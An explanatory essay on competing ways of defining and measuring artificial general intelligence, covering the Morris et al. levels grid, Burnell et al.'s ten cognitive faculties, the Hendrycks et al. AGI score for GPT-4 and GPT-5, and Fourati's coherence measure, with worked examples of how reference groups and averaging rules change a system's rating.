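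The rating of DALL-E 2, an image generator, shows how easily raters can use the wrong reference group. Morris and colleagues rated it Expert because it produced better images than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw well, and against that group its misshapen hands might have kept it from being rated Expert. They add that in practice it may have been only Competent, because most users couldn't write prompts good enough to get its best images.

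The grid's other dimension, generality, has just two values. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this yes-or-no treatment, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares definitions of AI agents. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), their own paper, proposes five levels of generality for such agents. A system that could do half of all office work would be hard to place on the grid, because it does far more than a chess program but perhaps not enough to count as general, and there is no column in between.

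### How one set of scores can earn two levels

Placing a real system in the general column requires deciding which tasks to include and how many of them it must pass. Morris and colleagues leave both questions open and don't propose a benchmark. They write that a system can be assumed to have a level of generality if it passes "the majority" of an AGI benchmark at that level. But a few lines later they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100 percent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They hesitate to adopt a specific rule such as 90 percent.

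The choice can change the result. Suppose a system takes ten tests, and the testers compare it on each test with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Task | System's percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Solving mathematics problems | 96 |
| Writing a short program | 95 |
| Translating a letter | 93 |
| Summarising a report | 92 |
| Answering tax questions | 91 |
| Planning a journey | 91 |
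| Tutoring a pupil | 70 |
| Reading a chart | 62 |
| Learning unfamiliar software | 55 |
| Remembering a client's wishes for a month | 20 |

The system reaches the 90th percentile on six of the ten tasks and the 50th on nine. If "most" means more than half, it is an Expert AGI. If "most" means at least 90 percent, the same scores make it a Competent AGI, one level lower, because six tasks are too few for Expert but nine are just enough for Competent.

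The list of tasks matters as much. If the testers add two more memory tasks and the system does badly on both, it is at Expert level on six of twelve, which is no longer more than half, so the lenient reading gives Competent. The strict reading gives Emerging, because nine of twelve is only 75 percent. Both results assume the system at least matches an unskilled person on the tasks it does badly. Some tasks could also be compulsory. If an Expert AGI had to learn new skills at Expert level, the system's 55th percentile for learning software would rule it out whatever "most" meant.

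The rating also depends on who counts as skilled. The testers might have compared the system's translations with those of bilingual adults. If they used professional translators instead and the system fell from the 93rd percentile to the 60th, only five of its ten scores would be Expert, and it would lose the title even on the lenient reading.

It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has, as with Marcus's five tasks. To show that a system has reached a level, Morris and colleagues want testers to keep inventing new tasks until the remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice. That is a sensible way to investigate a system, but someone has to judge when to stop.

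### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues address the first of these questions by replacing an open-ended list of tasks with a fixed list of ten abilities. They call these abilities faculties and drew them from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic, and the last two are composites that use several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers | One ability within it |
|---|---|---|
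| Perception | taking in information from the senses | telling apart people who are speaking at once |
| Generation | producing text, speech and actions | controlling the rhythm of speech |
| Attention | focusing on what matters | ignoring distractions |
| Learning | gaining new knowledge and skills | picking up a skill by watching others |
| Memory | storing and retrieving information over time | remembering to do something later |
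| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions | finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | planning and controlling behaviour | holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving (composite) | solving problems in particular subjects | devising scientific hypotheses and experiments |
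| Social cognition (composite) | interpreting social situations and responding to them | working out what someone else believes |

The list includes several abilities that GPT-4's exams did not test, such as learning from experience and remembering events. Burnell and colleagues describe each ability by what a system achieves. For example, psychologists usually divide human memory into short-term and long-term stores, but Burnell and colleagues drop the distinction because a machine may not be built that way. They ask how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long.

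The idea that these ten faculties are enough for general intelligence is a hypothesis. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any one of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system that can't plan, for example, would probably struggle with a long project. They describe this expectation as theoretical and say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

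### From tests to a profile

The procedure has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate a single faculty as far as possible, so that a bad result shows where the weakness is. The tasks should vary in difficulty for people and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. The other requirements, such as private questions and outside auditors, guard against contamination and the other test faults discussed in the argument over naming a test.

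Testers assess the whole system, including any built-in tools, rather than the language model alone. Burnell and colleagues argue that companies often don't disclose how their systems are put together, and that customers don't use the model without its tools. But this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its *harness*, the software around it that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. A system that can search the internet might answer every question about medieval history while remembering none of it, so a test meant to measure memory would measure search instead. Burnell and colleagues therefore want testers to decide for each task which tools to allow.

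In the second stage, a large group of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The group should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want a wide range of people, but they also want to predict performance in real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire through schooling and fully develop only as adults.

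In the third stage, the testers build a *cognitive profile* by working out what percentage of the human sample the system outperformed on each faculty. A profile might show a system at the 97th percentile for reasoning and the 15th for learning. A single average of 56 would not show that difference.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. The first system falls below the human median on at least one faculty, the second is above the median on all ten, and the third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. They don't call any of these AGI. Even for the third, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws a conclusion, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

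Scoring the ten faculties separately avoids having to weight them against one another, but the abilities within each faculty still have to be weighted. Memory, for example, covers knowledge of facts, recall of events, practised skills and planned actions. A system with an enormous store of facts could score above the median for memory while forgetting what a client told it last week. Burnell and colleagues mention two ways to calculate the scores. Testers could simply combine the task results, or use item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability while allowing for differences between questions. Neither method can determine how much recall of events should count relative to knowledge of facts.

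### Tests that followed

The framework was published with hypothetical example profiles and no results for real systems. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient. There were good ones for problem solving and parts of perception, but many were public and so open to contamination.

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, ran a competition from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Entrants designed tests for the five faculties with the least coverage: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In their announcement, Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes and promised the results for 1 June. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one winner, zxsimon, describes entering tests of metacognition and executive functions with a partner and winning a prize for the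 executive functions test. The competition could supply the tasks for the first stage of the procedure, but a profile also needs the human sample.

Other researchers have used the list for a purpose its makers didn't plan. *Gubernaut* (2026), which describes a controller added to language-model agents, uses the ten faculties to separate what the controller changes from what the underlying model already does. Learning is outside *Gubernaut*'s scope. The list is useful to engineers as a checklist, but using it this way doesn't show how close any system is to AGI.

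Google DeepMind launched another benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, in November 2026. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), its 544 prompts test whether leading models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. The company also offered $50,000 to people who could find more tasks that the models fail. Reliability also matters for a cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, and they want every score to include an estimate of its uncertainty.

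### Skilled adults or a representative sample

The 2023 paper compares AI systems with people who have the skill each task requires, while the 2026 paper compares them with adults in general, provided they finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI systems on ten cognitive domains, uses a "well-educated adult". As with GPT-4's bar exam percentile, changing the reference group can greatly change a system's ranking even if its answers stay the same.

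The effect depends on how common the skill is. A system that reads chest X-rays better than 30 percent of radiologists would fall short of Competent at this task on the 2023 grid. A representative sample of 1,000 adults would probably contain no radiologists and only a few doctors of any kind, so the same system would score at about the 99th percentile. Nearly every adult can follow a conversation or recognise a chair, so for these tasks the skilled adults and the representative sample are almost the same people, and the system's percentile hardly changes.

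Comparing systems with a general sample of adults instead of specialists makes AGI easier to reach mainly where knowledge is specialised. The 2026 list includes legal, medical and financial knowledge as parts of memory, and a system can beat most adults in these areas without being good enough to employ. The standard changes little for attention or social perception, which most adults have practised all their lives.

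A general sample also measures progress poorly at high levels of ability. Once a system knows more law than everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise, although it may still be worse at law than every practising lawyer. Even the 99th percentile is estimated from few people, since only ten in a sample of 1,000 score above it. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify.

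The right comparison group depends on the claim. A hospital deciding whether to let a system read X-rays needs to compare it with radiologists. Someone asking whether machines have matched the ordinary human mind needs to compare them with ordinary people, since no human matches the best specialist at every task. A sample also has to be representative of a particular population, and Burnell and colleagues don't name a country. Samples from Finland and Brazil could have different medians on the same test.

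The performance level needs as much care as the group. To be above the median on all ten faculties sounds like being slightly better than average, but few people would manage it. If the ten scores were unrelated, the proportion of people above the median on every one would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Human abilities do go together, so the true figure is higher. With an average correlation of 0.5, at the top of the range that Ilić and Gignac report for mental tests, a simple model gives an estimate. Let a person's score on faculty *i* be

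Sᵢ = Zᵢ − Z₀, for i = 1 to 10,

where Z₀ to Z₁₀ are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve. All ten scores share Z₀, which gives any two of them a correlation of 0.5. The median score is zero. A person is above the median on every faculty exactly when Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven draws, and since each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, the probability is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Faculty scores that combine many tests might correlate more strongly than single tests do, which would raise the figure, but most people would probably still fail.

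Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores below the median on even one faculty as having significant cognitive weaknesses. But half of all people are below the median on any given faculty, and someone at the 45th percentile for attention can hold down a job and raise children. A cut-off at, say, the 10th percentile would better identify weaknesses that cause trouble in daily life. The median may still be a reasonable target for AGI, but a system that reached it on every faculty would have a more even set of abilities than most adults.

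### A human list for machines

Burnell and colleagues accept much of the case against judging machines by a list of human faculties. They think that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers. They call the list a starting point and expect to revise it. Text was an awkward case because language models take it in directly, while people have to see or touch it. They decided that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

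If AGI means matching people, a list of human cognitive abilities is appropriate. It is less suitable for judging how useful or dangerous a system is, because the profile would omit any ability that no human has. Machines can also be marked down for lacking an ability they don't need. For example, the list includes forgetting, which helps people store and retrieve information efficiently, but a system with ample storage and a good search method might manage without it.

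The faculties also overlap. Working memory, which people use to hold the intermediate steps of a sum, is listed under executive functions but also draws on memory and attention. Burnell and colleagues note that selective attention often counts as an executive function, and that knowledge of one's own abilities could be a special case of knowledge about the world. A single fault might therefore lower several scores, and a reader of the profile could mistake it for several.

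They answer that the faculties were never meant to work in isolation, and that some failures belong to only one of them. A system that can recall old facts but can't take in a correction has a learning problem. If it takes in the correction and loses it a week later, the problem is memory. This is a good reason to separate learning from memory when diagnosing faults. Whether AI systems vary in ten separate ways is an empirical question. Burnell's own 2023 study of language models needed only three factors to describe how their performance varied, though its tests weren't designed around these faculties.

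Tests that isolate a faculty also tend to be artificial, which is in tension with the 2023 principle of using tasks that people value. Morris and colleagues had warned that tests from human psychology may not be valid for machines and may not resemble real tasks. Burnell and colleagues respond that their tests can help explain why a system fails, but that anyone who plans to use the system for a particular job must also test it on that job from start to finish.

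### Ability without initiative

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that a system could have all ten faculties without using them on its own initiative. It might plan well when asked to and otherwise do nothing. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave initiative out. They distinguish what a system can do from its *propensities*, what it tends to do, such as taking risks. They want researchers to evaluate propensities separately.

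The 2023 paper treats autonomy similarly. Alongside the grid, Morris and colleagues rank working arrangements from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the later arrangements possible, but people may choose an earlier one for safety or enjoyment. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* rightly objects that the scale describes how people deploy a system, not its capacity to direct itself. This is a gap for anyone who thinks an AGI must set its own goals. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires "highly autonomous" systems.

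### A developer that defines its own goal

Google DeepMind's researchers are helping to define AGI while their employer tries to build it. Two of the three systems they rated Superhuman in 2023, AlphaFold and AlphaZero, were the company's own. Those ratings may well be right. Outsiders can check AlphaZero's strength by watching it play chess, but a claim of general intelligence would be much harder to check.

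*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates definitions by how well they could settle disputes over whether a system is an AGI. It rates the 2023 grid highly for making generality a separate dimension, for stating exactly what part autonomy plays, and for using levels, which make it harder to shift a single threshold for AGI. Its main reservation is that nobody has fixed a procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that selecting the tests, certifying results and making revisions all remain linked to Google DeepMind.

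The researchers have partly anticipated this. Morris and colleagues declined to write a benchmark, in part because they wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to contribute. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. These measures would make it harder for a company to exaggerate a score, but they would not determine who chooses the faculties, the human sample or the weight of each task. Morris and colleagues also want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, because no fixed list can cover everything a general intelligence might do. Adding two tasks was enough to lower the invented system by a level on either reading of "most", so whoever approves additions would have considerable power over the level a system is given.

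## The AGI score built on a theory of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by 33 authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives real AI systems a total score. The later paper by Burnell and colleagues does not combine its ten faculties into a total or report results for real systems. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, split this into ten abilities worth 10 percent each, and add up a system's marks. GPT-4 scores 27 percent. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 57 percent, or 58 in an earlier version of the paper.

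The ten abilities come from psychology. AI researchers had mostly argued about general intelligence without using the literature on testing human intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls this surprising, because that literature already defines the term. One of the score's 33 authors, Kevin McGrew, is a psychologist who did much to develop the theory behind it.

### How factor analysis produced the abilities

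The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, arranges human mental abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as naming common objects quickly. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, and the top level is a single general factor. Raymond Cattell separated reasoning from acquired knowledge, John Horn added more broad abilities, and John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 sets of test results for a 1993 book. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025).

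Psychologists arrived at these levels through factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between many tests. Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, pattern puzzles and number series. Scores on vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.7, as do scores on pattern puzzles and number series. Every other pair correlates at 0.4.

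If a single ability explained these results, each test would have a loading, λ, which measures how strongly its scores depend on that ability. The correlation between two tests would be the product of their loadings:

λ(vocabulary) × λ(knowledge) = 0.7 and λ(patterns) × λ(series) = 0.7

λ(vocabulary) × λ(patterns) = 0.4 and λ(knowledge) × λ(series) = 0.4

The two results in the first line multiply to 0.49, and the two in the second multiply to 0.16. If one ability explained all four results, both products would equal the product of the same four loadings, so one ability can't produce this pattern.

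Two correlated abilities can explain why similar tests have a correlation of 0.7 and the others have a correlation of 0.4. Each test would have a loading of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) on its own ability, and the two abilities would have a correlation of about 0.57 (0.4 ÷ 0.7). A more general factor could then explain why the abilities are correlated. With dozens of tests, researchers can use factor analysis to find narrow abilities, then the broad abilities that link them, then the general factor. They still have to judge how many factors to keep and what to call them, and some psychologists dispute parts of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory.

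Factor analysis uses only differences between people. If every adult remembered yesterday equally well, a test of that ability would correlate with nothing, and factor analysis would never reveal it. CHC is therefore a theory of how people vary, and it can leave out abilities that a mind needs.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the broad abilities as a list of what to test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates this highly, because earlier theory fixed the list and nobody can quietly drop an ability after seeing that a system lacks it. The paper treats the weights and the way the tests were adapted as separate choices that the team made for AI. The team also regrouped some abilities. For example, CHC distinguishes processing speed from reaction speed, but the AGI score combines them. If each had counted separately, speed would have had a larger share of the total.

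### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each ability is worth ten marks.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predicting what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solving a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | working out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
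| Working memory | adding a number to a list and then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | repeating a phone number after two days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | naming the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
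| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 marks more than GPT-4, ten of them for seeing and hearing. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a commentary on the score, also credits better mathematics and a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Khoja is one of the score paper's 33 authors. That paper treats GPT-4 as unable to perceive images, although OpenAI had reported exam results for a version that could. Part of the visual gain may therefore come from which version of GPT-4 the team scored.

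Each ability is worth ten marks, split among narrower abilities. For reasoning, deduction is worth two marks, induction four, understanding what other people believe two, planning one, and adapting to a rule that changes without warning one. GPT-5 lost two of the four marks for induction and the one for adaptation.

The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out which figure completes a pattern. Testers present the puzzles once as pictures and once as descriptions in words. In each format, a system gets one mark for reaching the 50th human percentile and two for reaching the 90th. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher on the descriptions than on the pictures, and conclude that the remaining weakness is probably in seeing the puzzle. If so, a system with poor vision loses marks for reasoning as well as for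 vision.

### Why both models score zero for memory storage

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Four of its marks are for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall.

To test whether the system can link pieces of information, testers introduce it to several invented people and give it a few details about each. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, they ask which of them is the botanist. In another test, a user asks the system to sign off formal emails in a particular way, and after a week's worth of experiences, testers check whether it still does so without a reminder. To test its memory for gist, they give it a new 3,000-word story and later ask about the plot and the characters' motives. Tests of exact recall might require it to repeat a phone number, name at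 least 90 percent of a set of words, or redraw a circuit diagram.

Testers always ask these questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Otherwise the system could look back at the earlier conversation, which would test its working memory. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts. Khoja and Hiscott explain that these models stop learning once their training ends, so each new session starts with nothing from the last one.

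GPT-5 can still recall many facts it learned in training. The battery tests this separately, under memory retrieval, where GPT-5 got four of the six marks for fluency but none of the four for avoiding invented answers. A system earns those four only if it makes things up on fewer than 5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of very specific factual questions. Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5's rate above 30 percent.

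### Strengths that hide a missing ability

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which might have surprised people who used it every day. An engineer can paste a company's entire code into the context window at the start of each session, and the model will discuss the project as if it remembered last week's work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to make up for a serious weakness elsewhere. Here, a large working memory substitutes for long-term storage. They argue that this method is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

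Internet search is their other main example. A system will make fewer mistakes if it looks up facts before it answers, but search hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences to update. The team worries that people who mistake contortions for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

Switching off tools exposes these weaknesses, but a definition based on capabilities doesn't obviously require it. If a system signs its user's emails correctly for a year, the user has no reason to care whether it stores their preference in the model's parameters or in a file. Banning the file makes the result depend on how the system is built, which capability-based definitions are supposed to ignore. Burnell and colleagues instead test the whole product and decide for each task which tools to allow.

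It is also hard to say which aids count as contortions. GPT-5 often writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and someone could argue that it is using its strength in writing to cover for weak reasoning. The team allows this, along with internet search for questions about current affairs.

The claim that contortions fail on long tasks is about behaviour, so testers could check it without banning anything. They could let systems keep their notes and search tool, and extend the tests to months of work with thousands of details. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, systems that depend on contortions would fail, and that would be better evidence than a score of zero under a ban. Tests without tools would still help developers find which part of a system needs work.

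### Solving a task and solving a dataset

Much of the battery relies on existing benchmarks, so the score could have the weaknesses of any test-based definition. To avoid this, Hendrycks and colleagues define each ability by tasks, such as recognising everyday objects in distorted images, and use particular datasets only as evidence. To pass image recognition, a system must get over 85 percent on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They usually treat such a result as necessary but not sufficient, because a system can solve a dataset without being able to do the task in general.

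Some datasets are sufficient under certain conditions. For example, a system earns full marks for arithmetic if it scores above 95 percent on GSM-8K and checks show that it hasn't memorised the answers and that its results hold up when the questions change slightly. These checks are important because OpenAI had included practice questions from GSM-8K in GPT-4's training data. The team suggests testing with reworded questions or similar new ones.

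This answers much of the argument against naming a test. When a dataset stops being useful, testers can replace it with a better one without changing the definition. The disadvantage is that graders have to judge whether a system can do the task. Hendrycks and colleagues think their descriptions are clear enough for people to grade systems themselves, and they accept that different graders may publish different scores. Readers can then decide whose judgement seems reasonable. That is good enough for tracking progress roughly, but it can't settle a dispute between a grader who gives a system 88 percent and one who gives it 93.

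*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the definition doesn't state whether a system may need a prompt to show an ability. Rewording the prompt changed GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam by almost nine percentage points, so graders who treat prompts differently could easily disagree about a close case.

Some of the paper's sample questions don't require the ability they are meant to test. In one visual working memory task, a system must watch a film of up to three hours and answer questions about it, such as whether a dwarf in *Avengers: Infinity War* is taller than Thor, or who took credit for levitating Nessarose in *Wicked*. A language model can answer some questions like these from what it has read about the films, without watching them. The team says the examples are only illustrations, and that getting them right doesn't prove that a system can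 do the task. Testers could use an unreleased film, just as the memory tests use a new story. But the paper reports GPT-5's marks by ability, not by question, so readers can't tell whether any marks came from questions with this fault.

### What happens when the ten scores become one

Even if each of the ten scores is right, the total depends on how the team combines them. The AGI score is their *arithmetic mean*, their sum divided by ten. As percentages, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their mean is 57. A high score in one area can therefore make up for a low score in any other. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed.

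A *geometric mean* multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. If one score is zero, the product is zero, and so is the mean. Small changes to GPT-5's scores affect the two means very differently:

| GPT-5's scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| as published | 57 | 0 |
| with one mark in ten for memory storage | 58 | 49 |
| with five marks in ten for memory storage | 62 | 57 |
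| without speed and hearing | 60 | 0 |

For this set of scores, the averaging rule matters more than the weights. Dropping speed and hearing changes GPT-5's arithmetic mean by only three points. Doubling the weight of memory storage to 20 percent, with the other nine abilities sharing the rest equally, lowers the mean to 51 percent. Switching to the geometric mean lowers GPT-5's score from more than 50 percent to zero.

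Neither result is a good summary. The arithmetic mean would give 90 percent to a system that remembered nothing from one day to the next but was perfect at everything else. The geometric mean can rise sharply after an improvement that a user would hardly notice. If GPT-5 passed the part of the memory test on recalling short sequences such as phone numbers, which is worth a single mark, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 49.

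Hendrycks and colleagues themselves use the 90 percent system as an example of how a total could mislead, and they recommend publishing the separate scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison fits a lowest score or a geometric mean better than the arithmetic mean they chose.

If AGI requires 100 percent, the dispute over which average to use doesn't matter, because every kind reaches 100 only when all ten scores do. The choice does matter for lower cut-offs and for statements about how close a system is to AGI. Khoja and Hiscott write that GPT-5 is roughly halfway to AGI, which is true only of the arithmetic mean. They also make a forecast about scores above 95 percent. Even with the arithmetic mean, a system with full marks for everything else would need more than half marks for memory storage to score that high.

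### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati avoids choosing one average by using a whole family of them. Let s₁ to s₁₀ be the ten scores. For any number p other than zero, their generalised mean is

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula doesn't work, but its limit is the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati takes the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1:

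AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, with p running from −1 to 1

"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". A system that does equally well at everything has a flat curve and keeps its score, while an uneven system loses most of its score.

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
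| Average over the whole range | 7 | 24 |

These figures use GPT-5's earlier scores, which total 58. With the final scores, the coherence measure is about 23. GPT-5's geometric mean appears as 16, when it should be zero, because Fourati replaces any zero score with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down. Without the replacement, the coherence measure for the final scores would still be about 22.

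The coherence measure is better at scoring the forgetful system that is perfect at everything else, giving it just under 40 percent, compared with 90 percent under the arithmetic mean. Half marks for memory storage would raise GPT-5's score from about 23 percent to about 57 percent, so the measure gives developers a strong reason to work on the weakest ability. Fourati makes the same point with an imaginary "GPT-6" that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 percent for memory storage.

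However, the range from −1 to 1 is also a choice. A single score of zero brings the average close to zero over nearly half of that range, so it limits the result however strong the system is elsewhere. Fourati defends the range as a compromise between an average that hides serious weaknesses and one that collapses because of them. He also points out that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have different scales and the match would have changed if the puzzles had been harder.

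The deeper difficulty is that a zero in the AGI score often means a system missed a cut-off, not that it lacks the ability entirely. A system at the 49th human percentile on the matrix puzzles scores zero for induction, although it beats almost half of people. Averages that drop sharply when one score is zero are suitable only if zero means the ability is completely absent. The zero for memory storage probably comes close to that, but many of the zeros for narrower abilities don't. When Fourati applies geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's score for hearing drops from 60 percent to nearly zero, even though the model got full marks for transcribing speech. He takes this as a sign that the published scores are inflated, but it may equally show that his method is too harsh for tests marked by cut-offs.

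A stricter average still can't detect an ability that nobody tested. Fourati also applied his measure to 17 benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 percent. He warns that such a score measures progress only on the tests included, and that a collection without tests of continual learning or long-term memory can't show how close a system is to AGI.

### Whether human abilities suit machines

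CHC is based on how abilities correlate in people, and they may not correlate the same way in machines. GPT-5's scores suggest that they don't. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person, because people have to remember lessons to learn mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a reasoning test may not predict a machine's other abilities as it does a person's. They don't treat the matrix puzzles as a measure of a system's overall intelligence, and they weight the ten abilities equally because they don't know which matter most in AI. Their score therefore uses CHC's list of abilities without relying on the correlations between them. This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves the score with less support from the theory. Decades of research on people show that the ten abilities are useful for describing human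 differences, but not that ten is the right number for machines or that each should count for a tenth of the score.

The list still has some value because it comes from an unusually broad survey of mental tests, so it includes abilities that AI developers might not have thought to check or might have preferred to leave out. Testing GPT-5 against it showed that the model couldn't store memories, which exams in law and mathematics would have missed. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that this is breadth across areas, and that the definition doesn't separately require a system to transfer its abilities to unfamiliar conditions. The nearest thing in the reasoning test is adapting to an unexpected change of rule, which is worth one mark in a hundred, and GPT-5 didn't earn that mark.

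### What a well-educated adult would score

The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but the paper reports total scores only for the two models. Many educated adults would fall short of 100 percent. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and geometry as well as multivariable calculus, and full marks in induction require scoring in the top tenth of people.

A few of the tasks aren't really human ones. To get all three marks for generating images, a system has to make short realistic videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Most people can imagine this scene but would need a camera or computer to produce the video. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this but include the task because they think general intelligence now involves turning abstract ideas into new images.

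In "A Definition of AGI", a score of 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the battery, not a typical university graduate. That makes the score stricter than the definition sounds. If a typical graduate scored 80 percent, GPT-5's 57 would be closer to an ordinary educated person's score than it looks, although no such person would score zero for memory, as GPT-5 did. Testing a few hundred adults on the same tasks would show how typical graduates score and provide the human sample that Burnell and colleagues ask for.

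The reference group also changes from task to task. Testers compare a system's speed with that of an average well-educated adult, but full marks in chemistry can depend on getting the top grade in an exam for American high-school students. The team lists as limitations that the examples are in English and that some of those on culture are American. A well-educated adult in Jakarta would lose marks for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

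### Doubts from a co-author, and the missing scores for 2026

Gary Marcus, whose five tasks for a would-be AGI appeared earlier, also signed the paper. He explained his reservations in a newsletter post, *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, on the day the paper came out. He thinks its main weakness is its reliance on benchmarks, which developers can game. He also calls some of the decisions fairly arbitrary, including the weights, and says he is not committed to the details. He signed because he supports the attempt to describe a mind with human flexibility, and because he thinks the main alternative, an economic definition, is misguided, since a product can earn hundreds of billions of dollars, as the iPhone has for Apple, without being an AGI.

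Marcus wants researchers to replace the tests as better ones appear, and he worries that the paper will lock in the current understanding of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other tasks and weights could be reasonable. But comparing systems over time requires a fixed set of tests, or at least a record of how old results translate to new tests. Otherwise a rise from 57 to 70 percent could come from a better system or from easier tests. Reynolds raises the related problem that the framework tests each system only once, so it can't show whether an ability is stable.

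Khoja and Hiscott use the score to forecast. They sort the remaining gaps by the research needed to close them and conclude that ordinary engineering will probably close all of them except memory storage. They think memory storage needs a breakthrough, but only one on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Unlike predictions of an undefined AGI, this forecast is one that other people can check, as long as they agree on how to grade the model.

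Checking progress towards it would require new scores. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appears to be no published AGI score for any model released in 2026. The 57 percent and the zero for memory storage are for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, and later systems may have different strengths and weaknesses.

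## ARC-AGI, a benchmark for learning new skills

Adapting to an unexpected change of rule counts for 1% of the AGI score. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) treated such adaptation as the core of intelligence. He argued that a system's skill at a task is a poor measure of its intelligence, defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and published a set of puzzles to measure it. The puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1 (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), have had two successors. AI systems have since reached high scores on all three versions, and took only six months to do so on the third.

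### Two ways to buy skill

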